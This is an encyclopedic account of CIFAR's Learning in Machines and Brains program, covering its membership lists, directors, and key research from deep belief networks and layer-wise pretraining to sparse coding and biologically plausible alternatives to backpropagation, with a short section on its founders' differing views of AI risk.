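# Members and fellows of CIFAR's Learning in Machines and Brains program, 2004 to 2026

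## The program, its membership titles and the lists that survive

Learning in Machines and Brains (LMB) is a research program of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a Toronto organization founded in 1982 that funds networks of researchers who stay at their own universities and companies. The program started in 2004 as Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (NCAP), led by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Its members study learning, some in brains and some in machines. Hinton and two other early members, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for developing deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI.

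Accounts written after that success tend to group students, co-authors and guest lecturers with the people CIFAR had appointed. CIFAR's own pages also give conflicting dates and titles in some cases.

### How a CIFAR program works

Members keep their jobs when they join a CIFAR program. CIFAR brings each group together a few times a year and gives its fellows some research money that they can spend as they like. *Convening Great Minds* (2018), CIFAR's annual report for 2017–18, counts 373 researchers in 12 programs and 29 program meetings that year, an average of between two and three per program. Those meetings also drew 275 guests, which is one reason a name on a meeting's agenda proves little about membership. Smaller grants paid for workshops, visits between fellows, and trainees shared by two or more fellows.

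The institute has grown since. CIFAR (2025) counts 502 people in its research community, but that total includes 126 Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, whom CIFAR supports through a separate national AI strategy. Holding a chair does not make someone a member of LMB, though several chairs are also members.

The program also runs a summer school. The first, in Toronto in 2005, had 28 participants selected through a competition, according to Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*. The school now has more than 2,700 alumni. Attending it, like attending a meeting as a guest, is not an appointment to the program.

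### What the program set out to study

Hinton, Bengio, the computer scientist David Fleet and others proposed the program to CIFAR. Sandusky quotes their proposal, which aimed to find out "how the brain learns and interprets visual information" and to use the answer to build machines that learn as people do. Vision remained central for years. When CIFAR (2010) advertised a postdoctoral post, it asked for research on how visual systems can be learned, preferably with some relevance to biological ones. A similar notice that Bengio circulated, with a deadline in January 2013, still asked for work on vision, but specifically vision achieved "by learning deep representations". The statement of aims on the program's current web page, CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, does not mention vision. The stated aim is to understand the computational and mathematical principles that make intelligence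 possible through learning in neural networks, whether in brains or in machines.

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives raw data, such as pixel values, and each later layer works on the output of the one before it. A network with many layers is called "deep", which is where the term "deep learning" comes from.

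Such a network learns by changing its weights to lower a cost *C*, which measures how far its output is from the desired one. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate the changes. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule to find ∂*C*/∂*w* for every weight *w*, the rate at which the cost changes with that weight. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the cost, from *w* to *w* − η ∂*C*/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step. Researchers use the term credit assignment for the problem of finding which of perhaps millions of connections caused the error, and a brain that learns from its mistakes has to solve some version of it too.

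*Deep Learning Summer School 2015* (Bengio, Memisevic and LeCun, 2015) lists three ways for deep networks to learn. In supervised learning, a person supplies the right answer with each example, such as the word "cat" with a photograph. In unsupervised learning, the network has to find structure in the data without such labels. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives rewards or penalties, and learns which actions bring more reward in the long run.

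The program's two halves, neuroscience and machine learning, approach learning very differently. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) describe neuroscientists as focused on the detailed codes, dynamics and circuits of the brain, while machine-learning researchers mostly do without designed circuits and rely on "brute force optimization of a cost function", often from a simple and fairly uniform starting structure. CIFAR expects that each field can use what the other knows, and its current page commits the program to exchange between the two.

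### Renewals and the change of name

CIFAR programs must apply for renewal to continue. LMB was renewed in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025. The 2017–18 annual report describes the competition before the 2019 round. Six existing programs were applying for renewal, while CIFAR considered proposals from 12 finalists chosen from 103 applications to an open call. One program in that report, on institutions and economic growth, ended in 2019 even though its members included several of the world's best-known economists. Before the 2025 renewal, LMB members met in Toronto for a combined review and program meeting, where ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, announced a joint training scheme with CIFAR (ELLIS, 2024).

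The change of name is harder to date because no announcement of it has been found. The notice for January 2013 still has the old name. An undated biography from Constellation Research calls Bengio co-director of Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception, which suggests that the old name was still in use after Hinton's time as director. The new name, Learning in Machines and Brains, appears in *Creating computers that work like the human brain*, a page by Brain Canada, a foundation that helps to fund CIFAR's work on the brain. It is in the caption to a photograph of a member speaking at the program's meeting in December 2015.

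The caption could have been written after the picture was taken, and the page's dates are unreliable. Its main text describes a meeting in Montreal in December 2016, just before the machine-learning conference NIPS, but NIPS met in Montreal in 2015 and in Barcelona in 2016. Still, Brain Canada uses the new name as the established one in a text about the program's activities in 2015 and 2016. The program was therefore renamed between January 2013 and about 2016, and the 2014 renewal would have been the natural occasion. Later pages often use the new name for the program from 2004 onward, so finding it in an account of the early years doesn't help date the change.

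The institute's initials also changed. The University of Toronto's page for the program's 2006 summer school, *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2006), uses "CIAR", while the page for the 2007 school uses "CIFAR".

### Titles

CIFAR's *Fellows & Advisors* defines most of the titles now in use. The table gives those definitions and the number of people in the program who held each title in 2017–18 and in July 2026. It counts each person once, so a senior fellow who was also co-director appears only as co-director.

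| Title | CIFAR's present definition, in brief | 2017–18 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program co-director | A fellow with a strong vision for the program and the ability to lead people from several disciplines | 2 | 2 |
| Associate director | An optional post that gives an emerging scholar a chance to lead | 1 | 0 |
| Fellow | An internationally recognized researcher who joins at the invitation of co-directors and advisors and receives unrestricted research support every year | 6 | 13 |
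| Associate fellow | The same recognition and the same invitation, with no mention of yearly support | 15 | 9 |
| Advisor | A preeminent scholar on a committee, usually of six to eight, that guides the program | 6 | 5 |
| Global Scholar | An early-career researcher who joins for two years with unrestricted research support | 3 | 3 |
| Senior fellow | None | 13 | 0 |
| Distinguished fellow | None | 1 | 1 |

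The difference between a fellow and an associate fellow is thus financial, at least on paper. The associate fellows of 2017–18 included Andrew Ng, Ilya Sutskever and Richard Sutton, so the title does not imply less eminence.

Senior fellow is the main title no longer in use. In 2017–18 it was the most common rank after associate fellow, and the two would have been tied if two senior fellows had not been directing the program. A change from "senior fellow" in an old list to "fellow" in a new one does not indicate a demotion. The title of distinguished fellow is still in use, and Hinton is the only person in the program who holds it.

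The title of junior fellow has disappeared too. It was a two-year postdoctoral job for someone within about three years of a doctorate, at a Canadian university where the program had a fellow. The 2010 notice listed a salary of C$65,000 a year and C$5,000 for research. By 2017–18 the program had no junior fellows, and Global Scholars were its only early-career members. For years their full title was CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholar, after the foundation that gave the money. The July 2026 page omits "Azrieli" from the heading but keeps it in most of the individual entries.

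### The directors

- **2004 to 2013 or 2014:** Geoffrey Hinton, director.
- **From 2013 or 2014:** Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, co-directors, with Hugo Larochelle as associate director by 2017–18. LeCun left the post between 2018 and March 2022, Bengio between April 2022 and November 2024.
- **From 1 April 2022:** Konrad Körding (Kording on most English-language pages), co-director, at first alongside Bengio.
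- **By November 2024:** Timothy Lillicrap, co-director alongside Körding.

CIFAR has published both 2013 and 2014 as the end of Hinton's directorship. *Geoffrey Hinton*, a biography on its website, gives 2013. Its 2025 report gives 2014, which agrees with Sandusky's figure of ten years. Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists him as a fellow from 2004 to 2014 and as a distinguished fellow from 2014, but gives no dates for the directorship. He may have handed over in 2013, the year he went to work half-time at Google, and stayed on as an ordinary fellow until the program's renewal. That would explain how the two dates got mixed up, but this is a guess.

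The second handover happened in stages. The 2017–18 report still listed LeCun as co-director. In March 2022, the University of Pennsylvania announced Körding's appointment in *Konrad Kording Appointed Co-Director the CIFAR Learning in Machines & Brains Program* (Lerner, 2022), which named Bengio as the other co-director and left LeCun out.

Lillicrap's start is less clear. The ELLIS account of the Toronto meeting, dated 7 November 2024, already lists Lillicrap and Körding as directors and Bengio and LeCun as advisors. (The date is written 07/11/24, but the account refers to Hinton as a Nobel laureate, so it can't be from July.) Five weeks later, CIFAR's *Shaping the future* (2024) announced Lillicrap as a new fellow. Co-directors are by definition fellows, so the announcement was probably late.

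### The lists and their gaps

Most of the evidence of who held an appointment comes from three documents, and no full list of members from 2004 to 2013 has been found.

The 2010 job notice comes closest to one. It ends with the names of nine fellows: Nando de Freitas and David Lowe at the University of British Columbia; Fleet, Brendan Frey, Hinton and Richard Zemel at Toronto; Nikolaus Troje at Queen's; Hugh Wilson at York; and Bengio at Montréal. The notice is good evidence for those nine, but it leaves out every member abroad, including LeCun, because it was meant to show applicants where in Canada they could take up the post. Sandusky's article names several early members outside Canada, but it was written twenty years after the launch and doesn't include their titles or joining dates.

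A summer-school lecture alone cannot establish an appointment, because the students who organized the school invited outside researchers as well as fellows, according to Brain Canada. The lecturers in University of Toronto's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007) include Hinton, Bengio, Wilson, Bruno Olshausen and Yair Weiss, all of whom appear as members in one of the other documents.

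The best single source is an appendix to the 2017–18 annual report, which lists the name, title and employer of all 47 people then in the program. It does not give the year each person joined, and someone who joined and left between 2010 and 2017 could be missing from both documents.

A few headcounts from around that time are of limited use because they count different things. Brain Canada gives 38 members in about 2016. Penn Bioengineering's *CIFAR Names Kording Associate Fellow* reports that Körding joined 32 other fellows in 2017. Brain Canada's undated page *Learning in Machines and Brains* gives 41 researchers. However, it also says that they study what consciousness is, which is the subject of a different CIFAR program, so the number may belong to the wrong group.

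As of July 2026, the program's web page lists 33 people with current appointments. Counting every name on the page gives a higher total, because the Global Scholars section has 13 names and only three, Kelsey Allen, Quentin Bertrand and Erin Grant, are current scholars. Seven of the others have since become fellows or associate fellows and appear twice. The remaining three, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Emma Pierson and Graham Taylor, finished their terms years ago. The page also gives the psychologist Alison Gopnik two titles, fellow and advisor, and two programs, but does not make clear which title belongs to which program.

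CIFAR changes the list without notice. In March 2026 it still listed Bernhard Schölkopf as a fellow and Zemel as an associate fellow. By July it listed Schölkopf as an advisor and no longer listed Zemel.

The July page is least reliable on employers. It lists Larochelle at Google DeepMind, whereas his CIFAR profile, *Hugo Larochelle*, lists him as scientific director of Mila, the AI institute in Montreal. Joel Zylberberg is at York University in the page's list of fellows, but the text above it lists him as an associate fellow at the University of California, Los Angeles. Marc Bellemare's entry still includes Google Brain, which Google merged into Google DeepMind in 2023.

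## Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and their early machine-learning collaborators

When CIFAR launched the program in 2004, most machine-learning researchers thought that networks with many layers were too hard to train. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagreed, though they had come to the subject by different routes.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton was a fellow of CIFAR's first program, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics & Society, from 1987 to 1998. He told Do (2025), in *Reach 2025*, that he came to Canada "partly because CIFAR offered me a fellowship". He left in 1998 to set up a neuroscience unit at University College London and was back in Toronto by the end of 2001.

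Hinton had helped make backpropagation famous in the 1980s, but by 2004 much of his work was on networks that learn without labels. In 2002 he had published contrastive divergence, a fast approximate way to train them, and it became the basis of the program's best-known early result. As director, he also taught at the summer schools and worked with his students on speech and image recognition. His half-time job at Google ended in 2023.

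In 2026, Hinton is the program's distinguished fellow. He is also an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and chief scientific adviser to the Vector Institute, the Toronto AI institute he co-founded. His curriculum vitae lists the Vector post as unpaid.

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio, at the Université de Montréal, was studying the limits of networks with few layers. The popular method of the time was the support vector machine, which classifies a new example by comparing it with selected training examples. Bengio's group argued that such "shallow" methods can need enormous amounts of data to learn functions that a deep network represents compactly. One example was parity, or whether a string of *d* zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A support vector machine of the usual kind needs a number of examples that grows like 2 to the power *d*, whereas a network with about log₂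 *d* layers needs a number of connections proportional to *d*. This comparison supported the use of deep networks but did not provide a way to train them.

Bengio, later the program's co-director, gave a lecture titled "Deep Architectures for Baby AI" at its 2007 summer school. His group later produced two of the field's most influential ideas, attention and generative adversarial networks. He now chairs the program's advisory committee. He is still a professor in Montréal, and CIFAR also lists his affiliation with LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in 2025 to develop safer AI.

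### Yann LeCun

LeCun had already developed a deep network that worked, the convolutional network, at Bell Labs. It applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it can recognize a feature in one corner after learning it in another. This greatly reduces the number of weights to learn, but it depends on knowing which pixels are neighbors.

LeCun was at New York University by the 2006 summer school, where he lectured on object recognition and energy-based learning. An energy-based model assigns a number, called an energy, to each combination of input and answer. Training lowers the energy of correct combinations and raises the energy of wrong ones. Three of his co-authors on the accompanying paper, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, Raia Hadsell and Sumit Chopra, gave talks at the 2006 or 2007 school, but none of them is in the later membership lists.

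LeCun set up Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, around the time he became co-director of the program. He left the company, by then called Meta, at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. The new company works on "world models", which are systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. He remains a professor at New York University and is now an advisor to the program, whose web page still listed his old Facebook title in July 2026.

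### Three views of the danger

Hinton wants AI development to slow down. Asked in November 2026 whether AI might exterminate humanity, he said there was "a significant chance of that" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He thinks people could still prevent it but are putting far too little effort into finding out how. He also warned of a large-scale incident as soon as 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems (Booth, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*). A month earlier, he had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

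Bengio is about as worried. In November 2026, CBS News published an article headlined *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. His response has been partly technical. LawZero's main project, "Scientist AI", is meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It could estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. Bengio and Hinton were also the first two authors of a 2024 paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks, which LeCun did not co-author.

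LeCun has long rejected warnings that AI could cause human extinction. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal*, in cruder terms, that the idea of AI threatening humanity was nonsense. He thinks language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that a dangerous system would need. For later systems, he proposes an architecture that can act only to complete objectives people set, within built-in guardrails. In August 2025 he named submission to humans and empathy as two of those guardrails. In November 2025 he accused AI companies of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence.

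LeCun and Bengio both hope to make AI safe by design, but neither has yet shown that his design would keep a system safe if it were more capable than its makers. LeCun considers the problem less urgent than Bengio does, largely because he has a low opinion of language models.

### The deep belief network of 2006

Twenty years earlier, all three were working on how to train deep neural networks. Backpropagation can in principle train a network of any depth, but deep networks that started from random weights usually did no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often did worse. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) proposed training the layers one at a time, without labels, and then adjusting the whole network. They submitted the paper to *Neural Computation* in June 2005, early in the program's life, and thanked LeCun for helpful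 discussions. Simon Osindero was in Hinton's department, and Yee Whye Teh, a former doctoral student of Hinton's, was at the National University of Singapore.

The building block is the restricted Boltzmann machine. It has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units, which come to represent features of it. In the basic version each unit is either on (1) or off (0). Every visible unit has a two-way connection to every hidden unit, and the "restriction" is that no unit has a connection to another in its own layer. Each possible state of the machine has an energy:

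E(v, h) = −Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ cⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ

Here vᵢ and hⱼ are the states of the visible and hidden units, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and the biases bᵢ and cⱼ set how readily each unit turns on by itself. The probability of a state is e^(−E) divided by the sum of e^(−E) over all states, so states with lower energy are more likely. A large positive weight between two units lowers the energy when both are on, which makes that combination more likely.

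The restriction makes the hidden units easy to calculate because, given an image, they are independent of one another. Each turns on with probability σ(cⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A similar formula is used to generate an image from the hidden units.

Training should make the real data more probable. The slope to follow for each weight is

∂ log p(v)/∂wᵢⱼ = ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ with data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ running freely

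The first term is how often the two units are on together when the machine is given a real image. The second is how often they are on together when the machine generates its own images. Measuring the second term accurately requires updating the two layers in turn for a very long time, but contrastive divergence stops after a few rounds, often just one. The machine infers hidden features from a real image, reconstructs the image from them, and infers the features again. It then estimates the second term from the reconstruction and the new features. The change to each weight depends only on the two units that the weight connects. Hinton and colleagues considered this an advantage, and it suited the program's interest in learning methods a brain might use.

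Stacking is then simple:

1. Train one machine on the images and freeze its weights.
2. Pass every image through it and keep the activity of the hidden units.
3. Train a second machine on that activity as if it were the original data, and repeat for as many layers as needed.

In the finished network, called a deep belief network, only the top two layers keep their two-way connections. The lower layers use downward connections to generate an image and separate upward connections to recognize one.

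There is a mathematical reason to expect a new layer to help. For any image v,

log p(v) ≥ Σₕ Q(h|v) [log p(h) + log p(v|h)] − Σₕ Q(h|v) log Q(h|v)

where Q(h|v) is the network's estimate of the hidden states behind the image. Freezing the first machine fixes both Q(h|v) and p(v|h). The next machine can therefore change only p(h), the model's account of which hidden states are common, and training it on those states improves that term. The two sides are equal at the moment the new layer goes in, so if the right side rises, the left cannot end up lower than it started. But the proof assumes exact training, and Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that contrastive divergence voids the guarantee. The case for the method in practice had to come from experiments.

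They tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Their network had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, ten label units at the top, and about 1.7 million weights. After layer-by-layer training, it misread 2.49% of the test digits, an unimpressive result.

Fine-tuning roughly halved the error rate. In an "up" pass, the network inferred its hidden states from an image and adjusted the downward weights so that each layer better reconstructed the one below. In a "down" pass, it generated an image from the top and adjusted the upward weights so that they better recovered the states that had produced it. After 300 sweeps through the first 44,000 images, the error was 1.39%, and further training on all 60,000 reduced it to 1.25%. The whole process took about a week.

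| Method | Uses the layout of the pixels? | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | No | 1.25% |
| Support vector machine | No | 1.4% |
| Backpropagation, hidden layers of 500 and 300 | No | 1.51% |
| Backpropagation, one hidden layer of 800 | No | 1.53% |
| Nearest neighbor, all training images | No | 2.8–3.1% |
| LeCun's convolutional network, LeNet-5 | Yes | 0.95% |
| Convolutional network with distorted extra images | Yes | 0.4% |

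The network misclassified about 15 fewer digits per 10,000 than the support vector machine. The difference probably wasn't luck, since the network's error stayed between 1.12% and 1.31% during another six weeks of training. LeCun's older network still did better by using the layout of the image. The 2006 result mattered because a general method, with no built-in knowledge of images, had successfully trained a deep network.

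### Bengio's study and the decline of pretraining

Bengio's group soon tested which parts of the training method mattered. In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (2006), Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues compared five ways to prepare a network for MNIST. All five ended with ordinary backpropagation using the labels, so the differences in results came from the starting weights and the depth. The second column of results covers networks with only 20 units in the last hidden layer.

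| Preparation | Test error | Test error, small last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Deep, restricted Boltzmann machines | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Deep, autoencoders | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Deep, layer by layer with labels | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Deep, random weights | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| One hidden layer, random weights | 1.9% | 5.0% |

An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, did nearly as well as Hinton's Boltzmann machine, so the Boltzmann machine was not essential. Using labels at every stage was worse, perhaps because each layer then threw away information that later layers could have used.

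Bengio and colleagues were puzzled that even the deep network with random starting weights fitted its training images almost perfectly, which is odd if deep networks perform poorly because they are hard to train. They suspected that a large last layer could fit the training set whatever the lower layers did, so they shrank it to test this. The randomly initialized deep network's training error rose from 0.004% to 0.59%, while the error of the networks pretrained without labels stayed at zero. That supports their explanation, although the randomly initialized network's test error did not get worse.

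They also found that the success of pretraining without labels depends on how closely the structure of the data is related to the answer. The shapes of digits are closely related to their labels, but the link is much weaker in predicting returns on cotton futures, where this pretraining left an error of 35.8%. Adding label information while training the first layer cut the error to 31.4%.

Pretraining initially helped convolutional networks too. The lecture slide *Unsupervised “pre-training” also helps for models that have more data* reports a 2006 result by Ranzato and colleagues in which pretraining lowered the MNIST error from 0.49% to 0.39%. But researchers later largely dropped layer-by-layer pretraining for image networks. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep convolutional network that started from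 random weights and learned from about 1.2 million labeled photographs. With that much labeled data, faster processors and units that were easier to train, the extra stage was no longer worthwhile. In 2020 Hinton returned to learning from unlabeled images, with a method that trains all the layers together.

### Teh and Salakhutdinov

Teh finished his doctorate under Hinton in 2003, and the two published together from 2001 to at least 2019. He is now a professor of statistical machine learning at Oxford and also works at Google DeepMind. No record of his appointment to the program has been found. He is not on the 2017–18 list or either 2026 version of the web page, and the acknowledgments of the 2006 paper describe only Hinton as a CIFAR fellow. He could have held an appointment that began and ended between those lists, but on the present evidence he and Osindero were only collaborators.

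In March 2026 CIFAR listed the deep belief network paper first among the program's selected papers. The membership list on the same page included only one of the paper's three authors.

Ruslan Salakhutdinov became a member of the program. He had been thinking of leaving AI when he met Hinton in 2004, but became Hinton's doctoral student instead. In July 2006 they published a paper in *Science* on using stacked Boltzmann machines to pretrain a deep autoencoder, which compresses data into a short code. Salakhutdinov spoke on this subject at the summer school three weeks later. His 2007 talk was on semantic hashing, which gives similar documents similar binary codes so a computer can find related texts quickly.

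He was a fellow by 2017–18, based at Carnegie Mellon University, where he is a professor. He is no longer on the list in 2026. Sandusky includes him among the program's "early international researchers", but he was a student in Toronto during the program's early years, and the date of his appointment is unknown.

### From summer school to membership

Three other student speakers followed a similar path. Hugo Larochelle, a student in Bengio's group and a co-author of the layer-by-layer study, spoke in 2006 about "zero-data" tasks, in which a system has to handle a category it has seen no examples of. He was a fellow and associate director by 2017–18, when he worked at Google and the Université de Sherbrooke. He is now on the advisory committee and scientific director of Mila.

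Roland Memisevic spoke in 2006 about learning how one image transforms into another, and later published on the subject with Hinton. In 2017–18 he was a fellow and worked at Twenty Billion Neurons, a company that taught computers to understand video. He joined Qualcomm when it bought the company in 2021. He is not a member in 2026.

Sutskever spoke in 2007 on using Boltzmann machines to model sequences, such as the frames of a video. CIFAR listed him in 2017–18 as an associate fellow affiliated with OpenAI, which he had co-founded. He left OpenAI in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence and became its chief executive in 2025. He is no longer on the program's list.

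According to schedules published by the University of Toronto, 37 people gave talks at the 2006 and 2007 schools in addition to the main lecturers. Only five of them were members of the program in 2017–18: the four described here and Mark Schmidt of the University of British Columbia. By July 2026, only Larochelle was still a member.

### Zemel, Frey, de Freitas, Welling and Ng

Richard Zemel, another of Hinton's doctoral students, works on how networks represent data, including ways to stop them from learning unfair distinctions between groups of people. He was a senior fellow in 2017–18 and an associate fellow until at least March 2026. At that time CIFAR still listed him at the University of Toronto, although he had moved to Columbia University.

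Brendan Frey, who also studied under Hinton, co-authored the 1995 paper on the "wake-sleep" algorithm, a precursor of the 2006 fine-tuning method. He later applied machine learning to genetics and founded the Toronto company Deep Genomics. In 2017–18 he was a senior fellow of both LMB and CIFAR's Genetic Networks program, but he no longer has a listed appointment to LMB.

Nando de Freitas works on deep learning and on Bayesian methods, which track how uncertain a system is. He was a fellow by 2010 and a senior fellow in 2017–18, and is now an associate fellow. The program's page still lists him at Oxford, although he has since worked at Google DeepMind and moved to Microsoft AI.

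Max Welling published with Hinton and Teh on energy-based models before the program began. He is best known for later developing the variational autoencoder, a way to train networks that generate data, with his student Diederik Kingma. He was formerly a senior fellow and is now a fellow at the University of Amsterdam. In 2024 he co-founded CuspAI, which uses AI to design materials.

Andrew Ng of Stanford was an associate fellow in 2017–18 and is not on the 2026 list. He worked on training very large networks and helped start the Google project whose network learned to detect cats from unlabeled video frames. He founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI and the investment firm AI Fund.

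## Neuroscientists, psychologists and vision researchers

The program's founders wanted to know how the brain learns to interpret what it sees, so they recruited people who studied vision as well as people who built neural networks. Vision was also a good test case for theories of learning. Neuroscientists knew more about the visual areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, than about almost any other part of it. Signals from the eyes pass through a series of these areas, roughly as data passes through the layers of a deep network, and cells further along respond to more complex shapes. Children also learn to see largely without anyone labeling objects for them, and Hinton was trying to get machines to learn without labels.

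At the 2007 summer school, three of the five main lecturers spoke about vision, according to the University of Toronto. Bruno Olshausen covered what scientists did and did not know about biological vision. Hugh Wilson spoke about binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and perception switches between the two. Yair Weiss spoke about illusions of lightness.

### Bruno Olshausen and sparse coding

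Olshausen trained as an electrical engineer before earning a doctorate in computation and neural systems in 1994. His *Biographical Sketch* lists his CIFAR fellowship as running from 2008 to 2019, so he lectured as a guest in 2007. He has directed the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience at the University of California, Berkeley, since 2005. He and David Field published his best-known result in *Nature* in 1996, before the program began.

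Olshausen and Field wanted to explain the behavior of "simple cells" in the primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to process signals from the eyes. Each of these cells responds to an edge or bar at a particular place and angle. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow had suggested that the brain represents natural scenes efficiently, with only a few cells active at once. Olshausen and Field asked whether a computer would arrive at something like simple cells if it had to represent photographs this way.

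Their model, called sparse coding, rebuilds a small patch of an image by adding up templates. Each template φᵢ belongs to one unit, and the unit's activity aᵢ sets how much of that template to add. The computer tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

E = Σₓ [I(x) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

I(x) is the brightness of the image at pixel x, so the first term measures the error in the rebuilt patch. The second term penalizes activity, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Counting the active units directly would make E hard to minimize, because E would jump whenever a unit switched on. Olshausen and Field therefore used smoother penalties, such as the absolute value, S(a) = |a|.

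Suppose a patch contains a line of nine pixels, each with a brightness of 1, on a background of 0. With a separate template for each pixel, nine units must be active at strength 1, and the penalty is 9λ. A single line-shaped template can do the same job. If its nine pixels each have the value 1/3, which gives it the same overall size as a one-pixel template, its unit needs a strength of 3 and the penalty is only 3λ. (A penalty on the square of the activity would be 9λ either way, so it would not favor the sparse code.)

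Learning alternates between two steps. The computer first keeps the templates fixed and finds the activities that give the lowest E for a patch. It then adjusts each template to reduce the remaining error, making the largest changes to the templates of the most active units. The templates have to stay the same overall size. Otherwise the templates could grow while the activities shrank, which would make the penalty ineffective.

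The templates learned from patches of natural scenes looked like short edges at different positions, angles and scales, much like the preferred stimuli of simple cells. Olshausen and Field compared them with templates from principal component analysis, a standard method that rebuilds images from as few templates as possible but does not require sparse activity. Those templates were patterns spread across the whole patch, so this kind of efficiency was not enough to explain simple cells.

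The result shows that one simple principle can produce edge detectors, but it doesn't prove that the cortex learns by that principle. Simple cells are also only part of the visual cortex. Olshausen's *Publications* list includes a 2005 paper with Field on how little was understood about the primary visual cortex, or V1. An earlier version was titled "What is the other 85% of V1 doing".

During his fellowship, Olshausen extended sparse coding to moving images and worked on a circuit in which units suppress one another until only a few stay active. In a 2014 study, he and three colleagues used a restricted Boltzmann machine, one of Hinton's tools, to find groups of neurons that tended to be active together in recordings from the cortex. One of the colleagues, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had been a student speaker at the 2007 school.

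Influence in the other direction is harder to measure. In the abstract for the Vision Sciences Society's *2015 Keynote* (2015), Olshausen credited models of the cortex with inspiring the multilayer networks behind deep learning. He has also written that sparse coding played an important role in developing them. However, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest had no sparse-coding penalty, although its first layer also learned edge detectors.

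### The problem with backpropagation in a brain

Sparse coding can explain the first stage of vision, but not how a brain would train many stages to work together. Backpropagation does this in machines, and several members of the program have looked for a way that neurons could do something similar.

In backpropagation, the error signal for a hidden neuron i is

δᵢ = σ′(vᵢ) Σₖ wₖᵢδₖ

Here δₖ is the error of neuron k in the next layer, wₖᵢ is the weight of the connection from i to k, and σ′(vᵢ) is how strongly the output of neuron i responds to a small change in its input. The term wₖᵢ creates what researchers call the weight transport problem. Signals cross most synapses in only one direction, so the error would have to return along separate connections with the same strengths as the forward ones, but no known mechanism could copy billions of synaptic strengths from one part of the brain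 to another.

Timothy Lillicrap of DeepMind and three colleagues published a way around it in 2016. They replaced the backward weights with fixed random numbers, and the network still learned. The forward weights gradually changed until the random feedback became useful. Lillicrap now co-directs the program, but he was not on its 2017–18 list, so he first worked with members as a collaborator.

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist then at the University of Toronto, was a fellow by 2017–18. He remains a fellow and now works at McGill University and Mila. In its 2018 report, CIFAR says its catalyst grants, which fund joint projects, supported his work with Bengio and Joel Zylberberg.

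### The 2017 model

Random feedback solved one problem, but a hidden neuron still has to keep the feedback separate from the sensory signals it is processing. Earlier models had implicitly used a separate pathway. Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017), in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, doubted that the cortex has one. Such a pathway would have to give each neuron its own error signal, which could be positive or negative. When the error was close to zero, random noise could flip its sign and strengthen a synapse that should weaken.

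They proposed that the shape of the neuron could do the job instead. The most common neurons in the cortex, pyramidal neurons, have two sets of branches, called dendrites. Basal dendrites, close to the cell body, receive most of the sensory input. Apical dendrites, at the far end of a long trunk, receive feedback from higher areas. In 2001, long before he joined the program, Konrad Körding, now its other co-director, had used two separate sites of this kind in a learning model with Peter König.

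In the 2017 model, the voltage V of a hidden neuron's cell body follows

τ dV/dt = −V + (g_b/g_l)(V_b − V) + (g_a/g_l)(V_a − V)

V_b and V_a are the voltages in the basal and apical dendrites, and g_b and g_a set how strongly each affects the cell body. The constant g_l is the rate at which charge leaks away, and τ sets how fast the voltage changes. In the main simulations g_a was zero, so feedback could reach the apical dendrite without disturbing the signal the neuron was sending forward.

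The simplest version learns to read MNIST digits with one hidden layer:

1. An image drives 784 input neurons, one per pixel, for a little over 50 milliseconds. They send spikes to the basal dendrites of 500 hidden neurons, which send spikes to ten output neurons, one per digit. The output neurons send feedback to the apical dendrites through fixed random weights.
2. At the end of this "forward" phase, each hidden neuron i averages its recent apical voltage and converts it to a number between 0 and 1, αᵢ(forward). This number represents a plateau potential, a long-lasting rise in voltage that real apical dendrites can produce.
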